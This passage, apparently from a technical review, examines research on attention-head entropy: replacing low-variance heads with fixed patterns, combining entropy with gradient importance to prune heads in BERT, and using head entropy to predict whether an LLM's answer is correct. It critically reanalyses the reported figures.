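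Li and colleagues then replaced the quarter of heads with the lowest variance and continued training. Perplexity ended 0.77% higher than in the ordinary model, averaged over three training runs. Replacing the same number of random heads in each layer nearly doubled that increase. The low-variance heads had broader attention than the rest, with a normalised entropy of 0.84 against 0.68 after adjusting for layer. They put only 19% of their weight on the 64 most recent tokens, compared with 41% for the others, so most of them weren't previous-token heads.

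When the measurement is made affects the result as much as the type of replacement does. In one run, Li and colleagues compared variance with a score based on how much each replacement changes the direction of the residual stream.

| Heads chosen by | Perplexity increase at once | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 5.09% | 0.67% |
| Change in the residual stream | 4.14% | 0.79% |

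The heads that were less harmful to replace at first were more harmful to replace in the end. Replacing a quarter of the heads at the very end of training, which left the model no chance to adapt, raised perplexity by 8.17%.

A head can be important even if replacing its attention with a fixed pattern does little harm. With the same number of training tokens, removing the low-variance heads led to higher perplexity than fixing their attention. A memory test also supports this. Li and colleagues trained the models to look up one of eight stored pairs, then gave them 64 pairs in a text of the same length. The model with fixed patterns answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 26.2% to 29.0% for the ordinary and pruned models. The fixed model lost this advantage when the text got longer instead, and the pruned models did better there. Li and colleagues therefore use low variance to find heads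 whose attention weights can be fixed, not to rank heads for removal.

### Does entropy help choose which heads to prune?

Pruning removes heads permanently to make a model smaller or faster. A common way to choose them is gradient importance, which Michel and colleagues introduced in 2019. It multiplies each head's output by a gate *m*, normally 1, and averages the absolute rate at which the loss *L* changes with the gate:

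$$I_h = \text{mean of} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} \right|$$

Setting the gate to 0 would be zero ablation, so importance is an estimate of the effect of zero ablation that takes little compute. The estimate can be wrong if the loss doesn't change at a steady rate as the gate closes.

Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, argue that this misses something, because a concentrated head and a broad one can have the same importance. They rescale importance and entropy to run from 0 to 1 across the model's heads, and combine them with a weight *w*:

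$$S_h = w\,\hat{I}_h + (1 - w)(1 - \hat{H}_h)$$

They prune the heads with the lowest scores, so of two equally important heads, they prune the broader one first. The table shows BERT's average results on the eight language tasks they used. Without pruning, the average was 86.80.

| Share of heads pruned | Random | Most concentrated first | Importance alone | Importance and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
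| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

Adding entropy to importance raises the average score across the eight tasks by 0.08 points at 10%, 0.73 at 30% and 1.93 at 50%. More than half of the gain at 50% comes from CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rises from 59.48 to 68.52. The average gain on the other seven tasks is 0.92 points.

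The paper's headline figures are much larger. It claims up to 15.2% higher quality and up to 2.04 times the stability, meaning agreement with the unpruned model, compared with pruning by importance alone. Both figures match the results on CoLA at 50% pruning, where agreement rises from 40.84% to 83.13%. The paper also reports an average improvement of 8.21%, but that is over random pruning, not importance alone.

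Choi and colleagues chose *w* separately for each task and pruning level, which favours the combined score. A *w* close to 1 gives almost the same ranking as importance alone, so a carefully tuned combined score should rarely do worse than importance alone. A fairer test would choose *w* on some tasks and apply it to others.

Pruning the most concentrated heads first did worse than random pruning when 30% or 50% of heads were removed. This is the study's best evidence that concentrated heads matter more than average in BERT, at least when many heads are missing. At 10%, pruning concentrated heads first did slightly better than random pruning, so BERT can evidently do without some of them. The main comparison doesn't include pruning the broadest heads first, a test that would show how useful entropy is by itself.

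The gain may also have little to do with concentration. On CoLA, pruning by importance alone removed heads mostly from the lower layers, while pruning by the combined score spread the removals across the model. Spreading them might help regardless of the heads' entropy. To test this, one could prune the least important heads in each layer, removing as many from each layer as the combined score does. Li and colleagues used that kind of control for their random heads.

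### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Even if no head is important, entropy can also be useful. *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict which of a model's answers are right. This is the first version of the paper discussed earlier for its link between Rényi-2 entropy and the sensitivity of attention weights.

Each head's Rényi-2 entropy, averaged over the tokens of the answer, was an input to a logistic regression. The trained regression gave each head a weight and turned the weighted sum into a probability that the answer was correct. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from supplied passages) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions), with 50,000 training examples from each.

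They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column shows the average result when they trained on one dataset and tested on the others.

| Model | Same dataset | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
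| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.76 |

For comparison, Lookback Lens, which uses how each head divides its attention between the supplied text and the newly generated tokens, averaged 0.86 on the same dataset and 0.70 on unseen ones. The spread of attention therefore carried over to new datasets better than this measure of where attention goes. Entropy computed only on the question's tokens, before the model had written anything, still averaged 0.74, though only 0.60 on HotpotQA.

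Higher entropy counted towards correctness in some heads and against it in others, so these results don't show that concentrated attention is a sign of a correct answer. Ostmeier and colleagues say that their theory doesn't fully explain why the heads differ. They also didn't intervene on the heads, so the entropies may reflect the difficulty of a question without affecting the answer.

Length could contribute too, because the entropies aren't adjusted for the number of visible keys. The Qwen3 models wrote an average of about 200 to 520 tokens of reasoning before answering, and the Llama models wrote none. If wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, entropy in the answer could be higher for wrong answers on every dataset, which might be why the Qwen3 results transfer better. A classifier given only the token counts would show how much of the result can be explained by length.

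The later version, *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, adds two datasets, FEVER (claims to verify) and MATH (mathematics problems), and replaces Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma-4-12B. It also replaces the Rényi-2 entropy *H*₂ with the sensitivity measure described earlier, 1 − exp(−*H*₂), which changes the averages over rows.

| Rényi-2 effective number of keys | *H*₂ (nats) | 1 − exp(−*H*₂) |
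|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 5.30 | 0.995 |

The new measure hardly distinguishes 20 keys from 200, so text length should have less influence on heads with broad attention.

In the later version, the trained classifier's average AUROC is 0.867 within a dataset and falls by 0.131 to 0.736 on unseen datasets. A plain average over all heads, with no training, also scores 0.736. The weights the classifier learns for individual heads therefore seem to help only on the dataset it was trained on.

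The later version also compares the plain average with a classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. It reports that this classifier has an AUROC of 0.739 on unseen datasets, but also that such classifiers lose 0.299 when they move to a new dataset. These figures imply an AUROC of 1.038 on the original dataset, which is above the maximum of 1, so they must come from different sets of experiments or one of them is wrong.
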